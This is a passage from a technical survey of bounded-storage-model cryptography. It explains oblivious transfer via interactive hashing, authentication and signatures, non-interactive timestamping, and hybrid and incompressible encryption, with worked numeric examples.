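Christian Cachin, Claude Crépeau and Julien Marcil published the first practical version of this idea in 1998, and later protocols follow the same plan.

1. Alice and Bob each store the bits at n random positions in X, as in key agreement from overlapping samples. Afterwards only Alice announces her positions, so Bob knows which ones they have in common and she doesn't.
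2. They agree on two small sets of Alice's positions. Bob knows the bits in one of them because it consists of common positions. The other is essentially random.
3. Bob tells Alice which set to use for which message. She extracts a pad from each set and sends both messages encrypted.

If X has 10^15 bits and Alice and Bob each store 10^9 of them, they can expect to have 1,000 positions in common. Bob's instruction in step 3 does not reveal his choice, because Alice does not know which set is his.

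The difficulty is in step 2. If Bob could choose both sets, he could cheat by choosing two that he knows. Suppose he stores 80 per cent of X. The probability that he knows every bit in a random set of 1,000 positions is only 2^−322, but he could easily make up two sets from the positions he stored. Alice can't choose the sets either, because she doesn't know which positions Bob has.

### Interactive hashing

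Interactive hashing solves this problem. Bob starts with one string, which could describe a position or a set of positions. The protocol narrows the possibilities to two strings, one of which is his. Alice cannot tell which one is his, and Bob cannot control both.

Naor, Ostrovsky, Venkatesan and Yung designed the original protocol, in which Alice asks for the parity of randomly marked bits in Bob's string, one question at a time. Suppose his string is 101:

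| Alice's question | Meaning | Bob's answer | Strings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | XOR of the first two bits | 1 | 010, 011, 100, 101 |
| 011 | XOR of the last two bits | 1 | 010, 101 |

Alice chooses each question so that its answer can't be deduced from the earlier answers. Each answer therefore halves the number of possible strings, and t − 1 questions leave two possibilities for a string of t bits. Bob would have given the same answers if his string had been 010, so Alice can't tell which of the two is his, even with unlimited computing power.

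A dishonest Bob doesn't have to decide on a string in advance. Call a string bad if he knows the corresponding bits of X and so would like it to be one of the final two. Suppose his strings are 100 bits long and about one in a million (2^80 of the 2^100) is bad. Each random question splits the remaining bad strings roughly in half, so neither answer lets him keep many more of them than the other. After 80 questions, about a million strings are possible and only about one of them is bad. The other 19 questions then leave two strings, which are very unlikely to both be bad.

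The questions have to come one at a time, because if Bob saw all 99 before answering any, he could look for two bad strings that give the same answer to every question. There are about 2^159 pairs of bad strings, and each pair agrees on all the answers with probability about 2^−100, so he would have about 2^59 pairs to choose from.

### From thousands of rounds to five messages

The 1998 protocol is secure against a Bob who stores any fixed fraction of X, but Alice and Bob each need about m^(2/3) bits of storage. Its failure probability is also high, of order k^(−1/3), though repeating the protocol can reduce it. Ignoring constant factors, a broadcast of 10^15 bits would require each of them to store about 10^10 bits (1.25 GB), and the protocol would fail with probability of about one in 100,000.

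*Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model* (Ding, 2001) removed a step that extracted one nearly random bit from each large block of stored data. Each pad is instead the XOR of the bits in a set, as in hyper-encryption. Alice and Bob must each store on the order of √(λk) bits, and Bob's chance of learning both secrets falls exponentially as the security parameter λ grows. For k = 10^15 and λ = 1,000, each stores about 500 MB, not counting the positions.

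Ding's protocol still needs many rounds. With these numbers, Bob's set takes about 22,000 bits to describe, so Alice has to ask Bob roughly 22,000 questions to transfer one secret bit. The protocol also uses two successive broadcasts and assumes a limit on what Bob can store after each.

Ding and colleagues reduced the conversation after a single broadcast to five messages. Their interactive hashing protocol has only two questions:

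1. Alice sends a function that scrambles all possible strings almost randomly.
2. Bob applies it to his string and sends back most of the result, but not the last few bits.
3. Alice sends a second function, which maps exactly two of the possible endings to each output.
4. Bob sends the output for his ending, which leaves two strings.

In the example with 100-bit strings, Bob would send 73 bits in step 2. His answer leaves about 134 million possible strings, of which on average 128 are bad. The scrambling makes it very unlikely that any answer leaves more than three times as many bad strings. The chance that the second function pairs any two of them is then less than about one in 1,800. This is much higher than the fraction of bad strings, which is about one in a million, but both shrink exponentially as more positions are chosen.

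Alice can send her positions together with the first function, and Bob can add his instruction about the pads to his last answer. Alice then sends her encrypted secrets as the fifth message.

Earlier protocols failed about half the time even when both parties were honest, because the second string might not describe a set. For example, there are 20 ways to choose three positions out of six. Numbering them takes five bits, but there are 32 five-bit strings, so 12 of them describe no set. Ding and colleagues give each set many numbers. With ten bits, each of the 20 sets can have 51 numbers, leaving only four of the 1,024 strings unused. Their protocol can also transfer long secrets in one run, while the earlier ones transferred one bit.

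The proof must also account for Bob receiving both encrypted secrets. The two sets may overlap, so the pad he can read might reveal something about the pad he shouldn't know. The proof therefore uses pads short enough that learning one leaves him with plenty of uncertainty about the other set.

### A protocol for any memory gap

All these protocols need n to be at least about √m. They could not do much better, because oblivious transfer can be used to build key agreement, so the quadratic limit for a single long round also applies to them. Dodis and colleagues got past this limit by using many long rounds, as they did for key agreement. In the simplest version of their protocol, Alice and Bob each need to remember only one position.

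1. Alice streams X to Bob, and each of them stores the bit at a random position, as in key agreement.
2. They use interactive hashing on Bob's position, which leaves Alice with two candidates.
3. If Alice's own position is neither candidate, they erase everything and start again with a new X.
4. If it is one of the candidates, Alice announces it and records the bit there. Bob records the same bit if the position is also his, and otherwise records a blank.

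In a successful run, Bob gets Alice's bit half the time, and she does not know whether he got it. If X has a million bits, Alice's position is one of the two candidates once in 500,000 attempts on average.

X has to be longer here than in the key agreement protocol, about m log m bits instead of 2m, because the fraction of positions Bob knows must be small compared with 1/log k. His chance of knowing both candidates is at most about that fraction multiplied by log k.

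To turn imperfect transfers into a full one, Alice and Bob collect 3λ of them, for example 300:

1. Bob has about 150 of Alice's 300 bits. He picks two separate sets of 100 runs each. The set for the message he wants contains only runs in which he got the bit, and he chooses the other set at random from the remaining runs.
2. He sends both sets to Alice. They look alike to her because she doesn't know which bits he has.
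3. Alice applies an extractor to her bits in each set and encrypts s₀ with one result and s₁ with the other.
4. Bob can calculate the pad for the message he chose and decrypt it.

A cheating Bob also has only about 150 bits, but the two sets contain 200 runs. He is therefore missing at least 50 bits, at least 25 of them from the same set. The extractor turns that uncertainty into a pad he cannot predict. The full protocol uses somewhat different proportions and, like the key agreement protocol, ends with a long round that stretches the extracted bits.

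As in key agreement, storing more positions reduces the number of long rounds to about m/n², times factors that depend on λ and log m. Alice and Bob then need a version of interactive hashing that works on whole sets. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Long rounds | Messages besides the long rounds | Storage for each honest party | Bob's chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
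| Cachin, Crépeau and Marcil | 1 | Many | m^(2/3) | About k^(−1/3) |
| Ding | 2 | Many | √(λm) | Exponentially small in λ |
| Ding and colleagues | 1 | 5 | Slightly more than √m | Exponentially small in a power of n |
| Dodis and colleagues | About m/n², times a power of λ | A few per long round | Any amount above about log m + λ | Exponentially small in λ |

### Whose memory has to be limited

In all four protocols, only Bob's storage has to be limited. Alice may record everything and compute without limit, because nothing Bob sends reveals his choice to her. His answers in interactive hashing fit both candidates equally well, and his instruction about the pads, or his pair of sets, looks the same to her whichever choice he makes.

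This suits a sender with little equipment and a receiver who might be powerful. If the sender is the powerful one, Alice and Bob can reverse the transfer. Suppose s₀ and s₁ are single bits. Bob picks a random bit r and acts as the sender, offering r and r ⊕ c. Alice chooses the first if her two bits are equal and the second if they differ. She XORs what she receives with s₀ and sends the result to Bob, who removes r to get s_c. Alice learns nothing about c because r hides it. The reversed protocol requires a limit on Alice's memory instead of Bob's.

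As with Eve, the limit on Bob's memory can lapse once the last long round is over. A joint computation uses a separate transfer for each choice, so the limit has to hold until the last transfer. Quantum signals would change how much memory each side needs. In the protocols of *Cryptography in the Bounded Quantum-Storage Model* (Damgård, Fehr and colleagues, 2006), honest parties need no quantum memory, but a cheater has to store at least half as many qubits as the protocol transmits.

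### Indistinguishability and simulation

A cheating Bob might ignore his choice bit and decide later what to ask for, so it isn't obvious what it means for him to learn only one secret. Ding and colleagues define this by indistinguishability. Before Alice uses either secret, there must already be one that Bob cannot learn, and from then on, changing that secret must make almost no difference to anything he sees.

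Simulation is a stricter requirement. In an ideal world, Alice would give both secrets to a trusted party, and Bob would name one and receive it. A protocol is secure if an efficient program, the simulator, can use this ideal service to produce everything a cheating Bob would see in the real protocol. The simulator runs Bob's program and plays the part of Alice. It has to work out which secret Bob is trying to learn, ask the trusted party for it, and make up a value for the other.

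A simulator with unlimited computing power can do this by examining Bob's memory after the broadcast and calculating how uncertain he is about each bit of X. Indistinguishability therefore gives a simulator, but it may need astronomical time. Ding and colleagues left open whether an efficient simulator exists, and Dodis and colleagues found one for their protocol.

Their simulator restarts the interactive hashing many times from the same point and notes which positions often come up as Alice's result. Suppose X has a million bits and Bob knows 50,000 of them. To have a good chance that Alice picks a bit he knows, he has to steer the hashing towards those positions. Even if he uses all of them equally often, each comes up about once in 50,000 runs, while any other position comes up about once in a million. The simulator can therefore identify the bits Bob knows from the frequent positions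 and use them to work out his choice.

The simulator must be efficient even though Bob can compute without limit. An efficient simulator shows that the protocol gives Bob nothing he could not have got in the ideal world with only slightly more computation. If the simulator needed exponential time, the proof would not rule out the protocol giving him the result of an exponentially long calculation.

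The simulator's efficiency matters in zero-knowledge proofs, where one person convinces another that a statement is true, for example that a puzzle has a solution, without revealing anything else. A simulator with unlimited time could solve the puzzle itself, so simply handing over the solution would count as secure if the solution is unique. With an efficient simulator, the verifier learns only that a solution exists. Earlier proofs against verifiers with limited memory guaranteed only that the verifier couldn't tell which of several solutions the prover had used. Dodis and colleagues obtained the first full zero-knowledge proofs in the bounded storage model with an efficient simulator and an arbitrary memory gap, but their proofs take many rounds.

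Composing protocols raises a similar problem when Alice and Bob use oblivious transfer inside a larger protocol that also relies on ordinary encryption. The usual security proof shows that an attack on the whole protocol, combined with the simulator, would break the encryption. If the simulator takes exponential time, it could break the encryption by itself, so the proof fails. Ding and colleagues therefore warn that their protocol can't safely be mixed with cryptography that relies on computational assumptions, although it works inside protocols whose security is unconditional.

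Dodis and colleagues let their simulator use more memory than Bob can. They regard the memory limit as a real-world restriction that makes secure protocols possible, and see no need to impose it in the ideal world.

### Computation among many people

Dodis and colleagues use their transfer protocol and earlier results on building computations from it to show that any number of people can jointly compute any function of their private inputs. The computation is secure even if all but one of them cheat together. Each honest person needs enough memory for the intermediate results, an amount that grows with the size of the circuit but not with the adversary's memory, apart from a small logarithmic term. The participants perform the transfers one after another, each with its own long rounds, so a large circuit takes a very long time.

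Liu and Vusirikala achieve a more modest goal with less communication. They use Guan and Zhandry's transfer protocol, which relies on the difficulty of learning parities, in the gate-by-gate method described above. With more than two participants, every pair performs a transfer for the mixed terms of each AND gate. Honest participants need memory of order n, and an adversary needs memory of order n² to break the protocol. The protocol is secure even if all but one of the participants pool what they have seen, but only if everyone follows it, a strong condition for people who distrust each other.

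Much of their work goes into definitions. Raz's theorem describes a learner as a branching program, while a participant in a protocol is a computer that exchanges messages with others. Liu and Vusirikala count the computer's working memory, output and current state towards its memory use, and show that Raz's bound still applies. Unlike Dodis and colleagues, they also limit the simulator's memory. The simulator may not be able to store the whole conversation, so it has to produce the conversation as a stream, which the adversary can read only once.

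### Commitment and errors in the broadcast

Oblivious transfer is also enough to build a commitment scheme, in which Alice fixes a value that she can't later change and that Bob can't learn until she reveals it. To commit to a bit v, Alice prepares 40 pairs of random bits, each with XOR equal to v. Bob receives one bit of his choice from every pair by oblivious transfer, which tells him nothing about v. Later Alice reveals all the pairs. To change v, she would have to alter one bit in each pair without knowing which bits Bob has, so her chance of escaping detection is 2^−40.

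These protocols assume that Alice and Bob hear exactly the same X. In *Commitment and Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model with Errors*, Dowsley, Lacerda and Nascimento (2015) instead allow the two copies to differ in a fraction δ of their positions and let an adversary choose which ones, so their model covers both noise and deliberate jamming.

In oblivious transfer, as in key agreement, Alice can send extra information to correct errors in Bob's copy. She has to send it for both sets, since she doesn't know which one is his, and a cheating Bob can use it to fill in missing bits in the other set. The more errors Alice has to allow for, the less uncertain he is about that set, and the less of X the protocol can let him store.

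Dowsley and colleagues calculate how many errors each protocol can tolerate. If X is perfectly random and Bob can store half of it, their formulas give these limits:

| Protocol | Highest error rate |
|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer with fast error correction | About 0.8% |
| Oblivious transfer with a random linear code | 5.5% |
| Commitment with a single message from Bob | 4.2% |
| Commitment with one more message in each direction | 11% |

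Nobody knows a fast way to decode random linear codes, so the second row is mainly of theoretical interest. The commitment protocols need no error correction, which helps them tolerate more errors. Without errors, a setting allows either every secure computation between two people or none, but the limits in the table differ for commitment and oblivious transfer. At an error rate of 8 per cent, Alice and Bob could still use the best of these commitment protocols, but neither of the oblivious transfer protocols would work.

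## Authentication, signatures and timestamps

Every key agreement protocol described so far needs an authenticated channel. Without one, Eve can intercept Alice's and Bob's messages and run the protocol with each of them, posing as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. She then shares one key with Alice and another with Bob, so she can read every message and re-encrypt it before passing it on. The limit on her storage doesn't stop her, because she only has to do the work of two honest parties.

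Alice and Bob therefore need a starting point, which may be a short shared key or one occasion on which Bob can be sure he is hearing from Alice. Against an adversary with no limits, a shared key must have at least as many bits as the number of messages it authenticates. In *Authentication in the Bounded Storage Model*, Dodis, Quach and Wichs work out how many more messages a key can authenticate if Eve has only m bits of memory. They use the streaming variant of the model. Eve can alter anything in transit, get Alice to authenticate messages of Eve's choice, and see whether Bob accepts. She wins if Bob accepts a message that Alice never authenticated.

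### Long tags

An authentication tag is a string that Alice sends along with a message and that Bob can check with their shared key. Some tags are secure even against unlimited computing power if Alice uses the key only once. For example, suppose Alice and Bob share two secret numbers, a and b, and calculate modulo 101. The tag for the message (3, 5) is 3a + 5a² + b, which is 84 if a = 7 and b = 20. To change the message to (3, 6), Eve would have to add a² to the tag. She learns nothing about a from the tag 84, because for every value of a, exactly one b gives that tag. At most two values of a have the same square, so her chance of guessing a² is at most 2 in 101, and a larger modulus makes it negligible. But if Alice also tagged (4, 5) with the same key, Eve could subtract one tag from the other to get a.

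In the traditional variant, Alice and Bob can get a fresh one-time key from every broadcast, as Ding and Rabin proposed. This works because everyone hears the same X from a source they trust. In the streaming variant, Alice sends X herself, and Eve can alter it on the way.

Dodis and colleagues use the same one-time key for all messages and hide the tags instead. Alice and Bob share this key and the seed of a locally computable extractor, which reads only a few positions of its input.

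1. Alice streams a random string X that is longer than Eve's memory.
2. While it passes, she extracts a short pad from X and calculates the one-time tag of X and the message together.
3. She ends the stream with the tag XORed with the pad.
4. Bob calculates the same pad, removes it and checks the tag.

Eve sees only tags hidden by pads she can't calculate, so she learns almost nothing about the one-time key, however many messages Alice sends.

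The tag has to cover X as well as the message. Otherwise, Eve could flip one bit of X in transit and see whether Bob rejects the message. If he does, she knows that the extractor reads that position. By repeating this, she could find all the positions, store only those bits of later streams, and eventually recover the whole key.

Alice and Bob's memory needs to grow only with the security parameter λ and a power of log m, so Eve's memory can be as large as 2^O(n). They can use the same key for up to about 2^λ messages, and Eve's chance of a forgery stays below 2^−λ. But every tag is longer than Eve's memory. If she can store 10^15 bits and each tag is twice as long, authenticating even a one-word message takes five and a half hours at 100 gigabits per second. The proof assumes that Alice tags one message at a time and that Bob checks one at a time.

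### Short tags

Alice and Bob can avoid the long stream by using the parity problem behind Raz's cipher. Their key is a list of random strings. The secret for a message is the XOR of one fixed string from the list and the other strings that the message's bits select. Suppose the fixed string is 1010 and the others are 0110 and 0011. The message 10 selects only 0110, so its secret is 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. The message 11 selects both, so its secret is 1010 ⊕ 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 1111.

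The tag consists of λ fresh random strings and, for each one, the parity of the secret at the positions it marks. By Raz's theorem, Eve can't tell these parities from coin tosses if she has too little memory. To forge a tag for a new message, she has to guess λ parities, which succeeds with probability 2^−λ. Bob also checks that the λ strings are linearly independent, because otherwise Eve could send strings of zeros, whose parity is always 0. Alice hashes longer messages before tagging them.

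This works because the secrets of different messages are XORs of the same strings. Dodis and colleagues do not know how to build short tags from the later memory bounds for other learning problems.

Ignoring constant factors, each tag takes about λ√m + λ² bits, and so does the honest parties' memory. If Eve has 10^15 bits of memory and λ is 100, that is about 400 MB, compared with 250 TB for a long tag in the example above. The scheme is now secure against an Eve with memory up to order n², and no scheme whose tags fit in the honest parties' memory can do better. As with the parity cipher, an Eve who can store about as many tags as the key has bits has enough information to break the scheme, and n tags of n bits each take n² bits.

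### Signatures

Alice and Bob need no shared secret for signatures, which anyone can check but only Alice can produce. Alice first streams a verification key of more than m bits over an authenticated channel. She keeps a short signing key, and each listener keeps a short digest of the stream. After that, all channels may be insecure. Alice doesn't need to know who is listening or who will later check her signatures.

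If Bob could reply during the broadcast, he and Alice could agree on a key and use the long tags described above. With a single message from Alice, key agreement is impossible, because Eve hears the same stream as Bob and can run the same program. Dodis and colleagues found that a weaker form, which they call set key agreement, is still possible.

1. Alice streams a random string divided into blocks. She and Bob each store a random selection of them, as in key agreement from overlapping samples.
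2. Alice announces which blocks she stored, and a random seed for each.
3. She extracts a short key from each of her blocks. Bob does the same for the blocks they have in common, and erases the rest.

Alice's keys together form her signing key, and the few that Bob also has are his digest. To sign a message, Alice tags it with each of her keys, using the long tags. Bob checks the tags whose keys he has. Eve also shares some keys with Alice, but to deceive Bob she would have to forge a tag under every key in his digest. She almost certainly lacks at least one of them, although neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. All the tags in a signature can share one long random string, so a signature is not much longer than a single long tag.

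Suppose Eve has 10^15 bits of memory, λ is 100 and each key has 1,000 bits. By the paper's formulas, Alice streams about five billion blocks of 100 KB, which takes 11 hours at 100 gigabits per second. She and Bob each store 1.4 million blocks, or about 140 GB, until she announces the seeds. Afterwards she needs only about 180 MB for her keys. They have about 400 blocks in common, so Bob's digest is about 50 KB.

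Signatures of this kind are impossible if m is much larger than n². By a lemma that Dziembowski and Maurer proved for key agreement, fewer than n² bits about the stream can account for nearly everything that Alice's signing key and Bob's digest have in common. Eve stores those bits, picks a random signing key that fits them, and signs with it. Given what she stored, her key is related to Bob's digest in nearly the same way as the real one, so he will usually accept. Eve can do this without seeing a genuine signature. Key agreement gets past the quadratic limit by using many rounds, which isn't possible here because Bob never replies.

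| | Starting point | Honest parties' memory | Size of each tag or signature | Eve's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tags | Short shared key | About λ, plus a power of log m | Order m | Up to 2^O(n) |
| Short tags | Shared key | About λ√m + λ² | At most n | Order n² |
| Signatures | One authenticated stream of more than m bits | About √m, times a power of λ | Order m | Order n² |

### The entropy of single blocks

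The security proof for signatures has to show that Eve is uncertain about individual blocks, not just about the stream as a whole. As with random sampling, this would be easy to show for Shannon entropy, but it can fail for min-entropy. Suppose a string has 1,024 blocks of 100 bits, all random except for one block of zeros in a random place. The string has at least 102,300 bits of min-entropy. But each block is all zeros with probability at least 1/1,024, so no block has more than 10 bits of min-entropy.

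Dodis and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding which blocks are good only after seeing the string. In the example, every block except the one with zeros is good, and a block that Eve knows to be good still has almost 100 bits of min-entropy. Their lemma covers any string whose min-entropy is a fraction α of its length. For almost every value of the string, about an α/2 fraction of the blocks are good, and each good block has min-entropy of about α/2 times its length, even if Eve knows all the earlier blocks.

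The proof adds up the surprises of the blocks, as Vadhan's does for bits. The total is at least α times the length of the string, so a substantial share of the blocks must have a large surprise. However, a block that is nearly always zero may have a large surprise by chance. The lemma therefore leaves out any position where a large surprise was very unlikely beforehand, and shows that large surprises rarely occur at such positions.

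In the signature scheme, at least an eighth of the blocks are good, so the chance that 400 random blocks include no good one is at most about 2^−77.

### Timestamps

Bob can check a streamed signature as it arrives, but he can't store it to show to someone else later. In *Disappearing Cryptography in the Bounded Storage Model*, Guan and Zhandry use this effect to design signatures, ciphertexts and programs that nobody can keep once the stream stops.

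A timestamp lets the holder of a document prove later that it existed at a certain time. Earlier systems required the holder to send something to a server or a group of verifiers when stamping the document. Moran, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2008), in *Non-Interactive Timestamping in the Bounded Storage Model*, wanted a system in which the holder sends nothing until someone asks for proof, so that nobody else learns of the document before then.

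Timestamping a document without sending any message at the time is impossible against an adversary with unlimited storage, whatever computational assumption one makes. If Eve has kept everything Alice received on Monday, then on Friday she can take a document she has just seen and do everything Alice would have done with it on Monday. If what Alice received includes a broadcast X too long for Eve to store, Eve no longer has the data she needs to do this.

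In this scheme, a public rule assigns each document a set of positions in X. Alice stores the blocks of X at the positions for her document, and these blocks are her stamp. The verifier doesn't know the document yet, so he stores the blocks at random positions, which he keeps secret. When Alice later sends the document and the stamp, he compares her blocks with his at the positions they both stored.

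Suppose X consists of 10^14 blocks of 50 bits, and Alice and the verifier each choose 10^8 positions. The stamp takes up 625 MB, and on average 100 of its blocks are also in the verifier's sample. If a tenth of the blocks in a forged stamp are wrong, the chance that all 100 match is about 1 in 40,000. In general, Alice and the verifier each need slightly more storage than the square root of the length of X.

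The rule has to prevent Eve from finding many documents that share most of their positions, because she could then stamp them all with little storage. Moran and colleagues use an expander graph to link each document to its positions, so that any moderately large set of documents has many different positions. They prove that Eve can't stamp many more documents than her memory has room for, even if she chooses the documents after seeing X. If she could, her stored data and a list of the documents would be enough to reconstruct a large part of X. Adding the remaining blocks would then give a description of X shorter than X itself, which is impossible for nearly all random strings.

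### What a timestamp proves

Eve can still stamp as many documents as she can store stamps for, up to a constant factor. With 10^15 bits of memory and stamps of 625 MB, that is about 200,000 documents. She could stamp 1,000 predictions of a number between 1 and 1,000, wait for the result, and show only the correct one. A stamp is therefore convincing only if the document contains something she could not have guessed in that many attempts. If the number had 20 random digits, 200,000 guesses would almost certainly all be wrong.

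Eve can also use other people's stamps. Suppose Alice publishes a stamped document claiming an invention. Her stamp reveals blocks of X that Eve may not have stored, and Eve may be able to use them to stamp a copy with her own name on it. Moran and colleagues show that no scheme can make published stamps completely useless to an adversary with unlimited computing power. They therefore require only that seeing some stamps helps Eve no more than a little extra memory would. Their scheme can meet this condition, but only with expander graphs that nobody knew how to construct explicitly.

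They also describe a much more efficient version for an Eve with limited computing power, in which the verifier stores only a short hash of all of X. For each block in her stamp, Alice adds a proof that the block is consistent with the hash. This version relies on the computational assumption that Eve can't find two inputs with the same hash.

### Proofs that bind only small devices

In all these schemes, the honest parties have little memory and the adversary has a lot. *Space-Deniable Proofs* (Dujmovic, Günther and Pietrzak, 2025) considers a smart card with little memory that proves its identity to a card reader with plenty. The reader should be convinced that the card knows its secret, but should not gain evidence of the visit that would convince anyone else.

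Their solution, which they call a non-interactive argument of knowledge or space, is a proof that the prover either knows the secret or has used a large amount of memory, without showing which. A smart card doesn't have that much memory, so the card reader concludes that it knows the secret. But the reader could have produced the same proof without the secret, by using its own memory, so anyone who sees the proof later can't tell whether it came from the card or the reader.

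The memory part is a proof of transient space. *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* distinguishes this from a proof of persistent space, which lets a verifier check repeatedly that someone is still storing a large amount of data. Dujmovic and colleagues give two versions. In one, the prover must calculate labels for the nodes of a graph that is hard to work through with little memory. In the other, which is more practical, the prover must find a root of a polynomial with few terms. According to a note added in a later revision, Salil Vadhan found a subexponential attack on the assumption behind the second version.

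Both versions also rely on a random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns an independent random value for every new input. They therefore lack the unconditional security of the bounded storage model. A prover with unlimited time could recompute graph labels as needed instead of storing them, and so fake the proof with very little storage. Ball and Guan (2026) report in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* that, as far as they know, every existing proof of persistent space depends on a random oracle or on ad hoc assumptions. They offer a way to replace these with more standard cryptographic assumptions and assumptions about derandomization, the removal of random choices from algorithms.

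*Contextual Chain* (Kim, 2026), a preprint on devices that often lose their connection, uses the same idealisation. Both parties feed the events they observe together into 256 hash chains, which take up only 8 KB. The verifier then picks one chain at random and demands a response within a short deadline. An attacker who missed some of the events doesn't know which of many possible histories took place, so she has to store results for a large number of them in advance. Faster hardware reduces the memory she needs because it lets her recompute more before the deadline.

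## Combining a memory limit with a computational assumption

Alice and Bob need about the square root of Eve's storage if they share no key and rely on a single broadcast, but very little if they already share a short key. They could get that key from ordinary public-key cryptography, for example by running a Diffie-Hellman key agreement, and then use it in a storage-bounded cipher.

Eve may be able to break Diffie-Hellman one day, but learning the short key after the broadcast does not help her, so Alice and Bob seem to need the computational assumption only until the broadcast of X ends. Harnik and Naor point out that it is much easier to trust that nobody can break Diffie-Hellman within half an hour than that nobody ever will. They study this setting, called the hybrid bounded storage model, in which Eve's computing power is limited until the broadcast ends and unlimited afterwards.

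### Why the shortcut can fail

The security proofs for storage-bounded ciphers assume that Eve knows nothing about the short key while X is being transmitted. After a public key agreement this assumption fails, because the conversation determines the key and Eve only lacks the time to calculate it. She may still be able to use the conversation to decide what to store.

*On Generating the Initial Key in the Bounded-Storage Model* (Dziembowski and Maurer, 2004) gives an example in which she can. It uses private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch an entry from a database without the operator learning which one. A simple version needs an encryption scheme in which anyone can combine two encrypted bits into an encryption of their XOR. Suppose the database is a grid with four columns and the user wants an entry in column 3. The user sends the operator encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0, one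 for each column. For a row containing 0110, the operator combines the encrypted bits for columns 2 and 3, where the row has 1s, and gets an encryption of 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, which is the row's entry in column 3. He does this for every row without learning which column the user wants.

Dziembowski and Maurer's key agreement consists of Diffie-Hellman followed by queries of this kind for the positions in X that the new key selects. The queries hide the positions from anyone with limited computing power, so the key agreement is still secure by the standard definition. But Eve can apply the queries to X as it passes, as a database operator would, and store the encrypted replies. When she later has the computing power to decrypt them, she gets the bits that Alice and Bob used.

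If X has 10^16 bits, it fits in a grid with 10^8 rows and 10^8 columns. With 2,048-bit ciphertexts, the replies for one position take up about 26 GB, and the replies for 40 positions about 1 TB. That is less than a thousandth of X, and better retrieval schemes need far less.

Such queries would be artificial in a key agreement, but some natural protocols have the same weakness. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data. If Bob sends Alice the short key under such a scheme, Eve can use the encrypted key and X to compute an encryption of the pad, without any added hint.

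### What a proof would have to overcome

The counterexample leaves open whether plain Diffie-Hellman would be safe, and Harnik and Naor show why this is hard to settle. Eve can phrase her question about a pad bit as the statement that some private choices fit the conversation and make the bit 1. The statement is very long because it includes all of X, but the choices that would prove it are short. If Eve could efficiently compress such a statement without changing its truth, she could store the short version during the broadcast and work out later whether it is true. Harnik and Naor prove that if an efficient method of this kind exists for certain standard problems, the hybrid model is no more powerful than the ordinary bounded storage model. Anyone who proves a low-storage hybrid scheme secure must therefore prove or assume that no such method exists for these problems.

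They also rule out black-box security proofs, the usual kind, which use any attack on the new scheme to break the underlying assumption without looking at how the attack works. They imagine a world with an oracle that finds solutions to puzzles and returns them locked. Opening a lock takes exponentially many further queries, so the answers look like random strings to anyone with limited computing power, and all ordinary cryptography remains secure. During the broadcast, Eve asks the oracle for imitations of Bob's memory, as in the attack behind the quadratic limit, and stores the locked answers. She opens them once her computing power is no longer limited. This breaks every hybrid scheme in which Alice and Bob store much less than √k bits and don't use the oracle themselves. A black-box proof for such a scheme would turn Eve's attack into a way to break the underlying cryptography, which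 is impossible because that cryptography is still secure in this world.

This result concerns a single random broadcast, whereas the everlasting key agreement in *On Bounded Storage Key Agreement and One-Way Functions* uses two long streams.

### When the shortcut works

Harnik and Naor found two additional conditions under which Alice and Bob can safely use the shortcut.

The combination can be proved secure if the parties have access to a random oracle. Alice and Bob agree on a key in the ordinary way, give it to the oracle, and use the oracle's answer to choose their positions in X. Eve can't prepare for those positions unless she asks the oracle about the right key before the broadcast ends. If she had a reasonable chance of doing that, picking one of her questions at random would give a reasonable chance of finding the key, which would break the key agreement. Security holds even if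 she learns all of the oracle's answers after the broadcast.

In practice, Alice and Bob would have to replace the random oracle with a hash function. The proof then no longer applies, because a contrived key agreement could include retrieval queries for the positions that the hash function selects. Harnik and Naor say the scheme can, optimistically, be seen as a heuristic. They also see it as a warning, since it uses a random oracle to do something that may be impossible without one.

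The other condition is that Eve cannot read all of X, for example because it arrives too fast or over too many simultaneous channels. The retrieval attack then fails because it has to process the whole string. As in Maurer's original cipher, Eve will almost certainly miss at least one of the positions used to compute a pad bit. If she often read them all, she could use the list of positions she read to distinguish the real key from a random one, which the key agreement rules out. The computational assumption is essential because without it the quadratic limit applies even if Eve can't read all of X.

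Together, the two conditions also allow oblivious transfer with little storage. Alice picks two short keys, and Bob gets one of them through an ordinary computationally secure oblivious transfer. She then uses each key to select a pad from X and encrypts the corresponding secret with that pad.

### Ciphertexts too long to keep

Instead of relying on a broadcast, Alice and Bob can make the ciphertext too long for an attacker to store. *On Forward-Secure Storage* (Dziembowski, 2006) describes a computer virus on a machine that contains a 5 GB encrypted file. The virus can do any computation on the file before it sends anything, but it can send out only 1 GB without being noticed. The attacker later gets the key, perhaps by stealing the disk that holds it or by guessing a weak password.

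Ordinary encryption gives no protection here. To encrypt a long file with a public key, Alice normally encrypts a short seed, stretches it into a pad, and XORs the pad with the file. An attacker who keeps the encrypted seed and the first kilobyte of the XORed file can read the first kilobyte of the original once she gets the key. Adding 5 GB of dummy data to the end of a short message doesn't help, because the message is still at the beginning.

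In Dziembowski's scheme, the shared key consists of an extractor seed and a second random string as long as the message. Alice picks a long random string R, applies the extractor to it with the seed, and XORs the output with the second string and the message. The ciphertext is the result together with R. An attacker who has discarded enough of R can't compute the extractor's output, even with the whole key. The second string prevents an attacker who can guess the message from testing seeds while she still has R.

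This scheme needs no computational assumption, but Alice can use each key only once. Dziembowski also defined a weaker, hybrid level of security, in which the attacker gains unlimited computing power only after choosing what to keep.

Guan, Wichs and Zhandry, in *Incompressible Cryptography* (2022), extended the idea to public-key encryption and named it incompressible encryption. They define it by a game:

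1. Eve receives the public key and chooses two messages.
2. Alice encrypts one of them, and Eve sees the whole ciphertext.
3. Eve reduces what she knows to m bits, somewhat less than the length of the ciphertext.
4. She receives the secret key and guesses which message Alice encrypted.

The scheme is secure if no Eve with limited computing power does noticeably better than chance. Eve's working memory is limited only between steps 3 and 4.

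### Hiding the seed

With public-key encryption, Alice and Bob share no seed, so the ciphertext has to include an encrypted seed. This brings back the problem of the hybrid model. If the encryption is fully homomorphic, Eve can compute an encryption of the message from the encrypted seed and R, and store only that.

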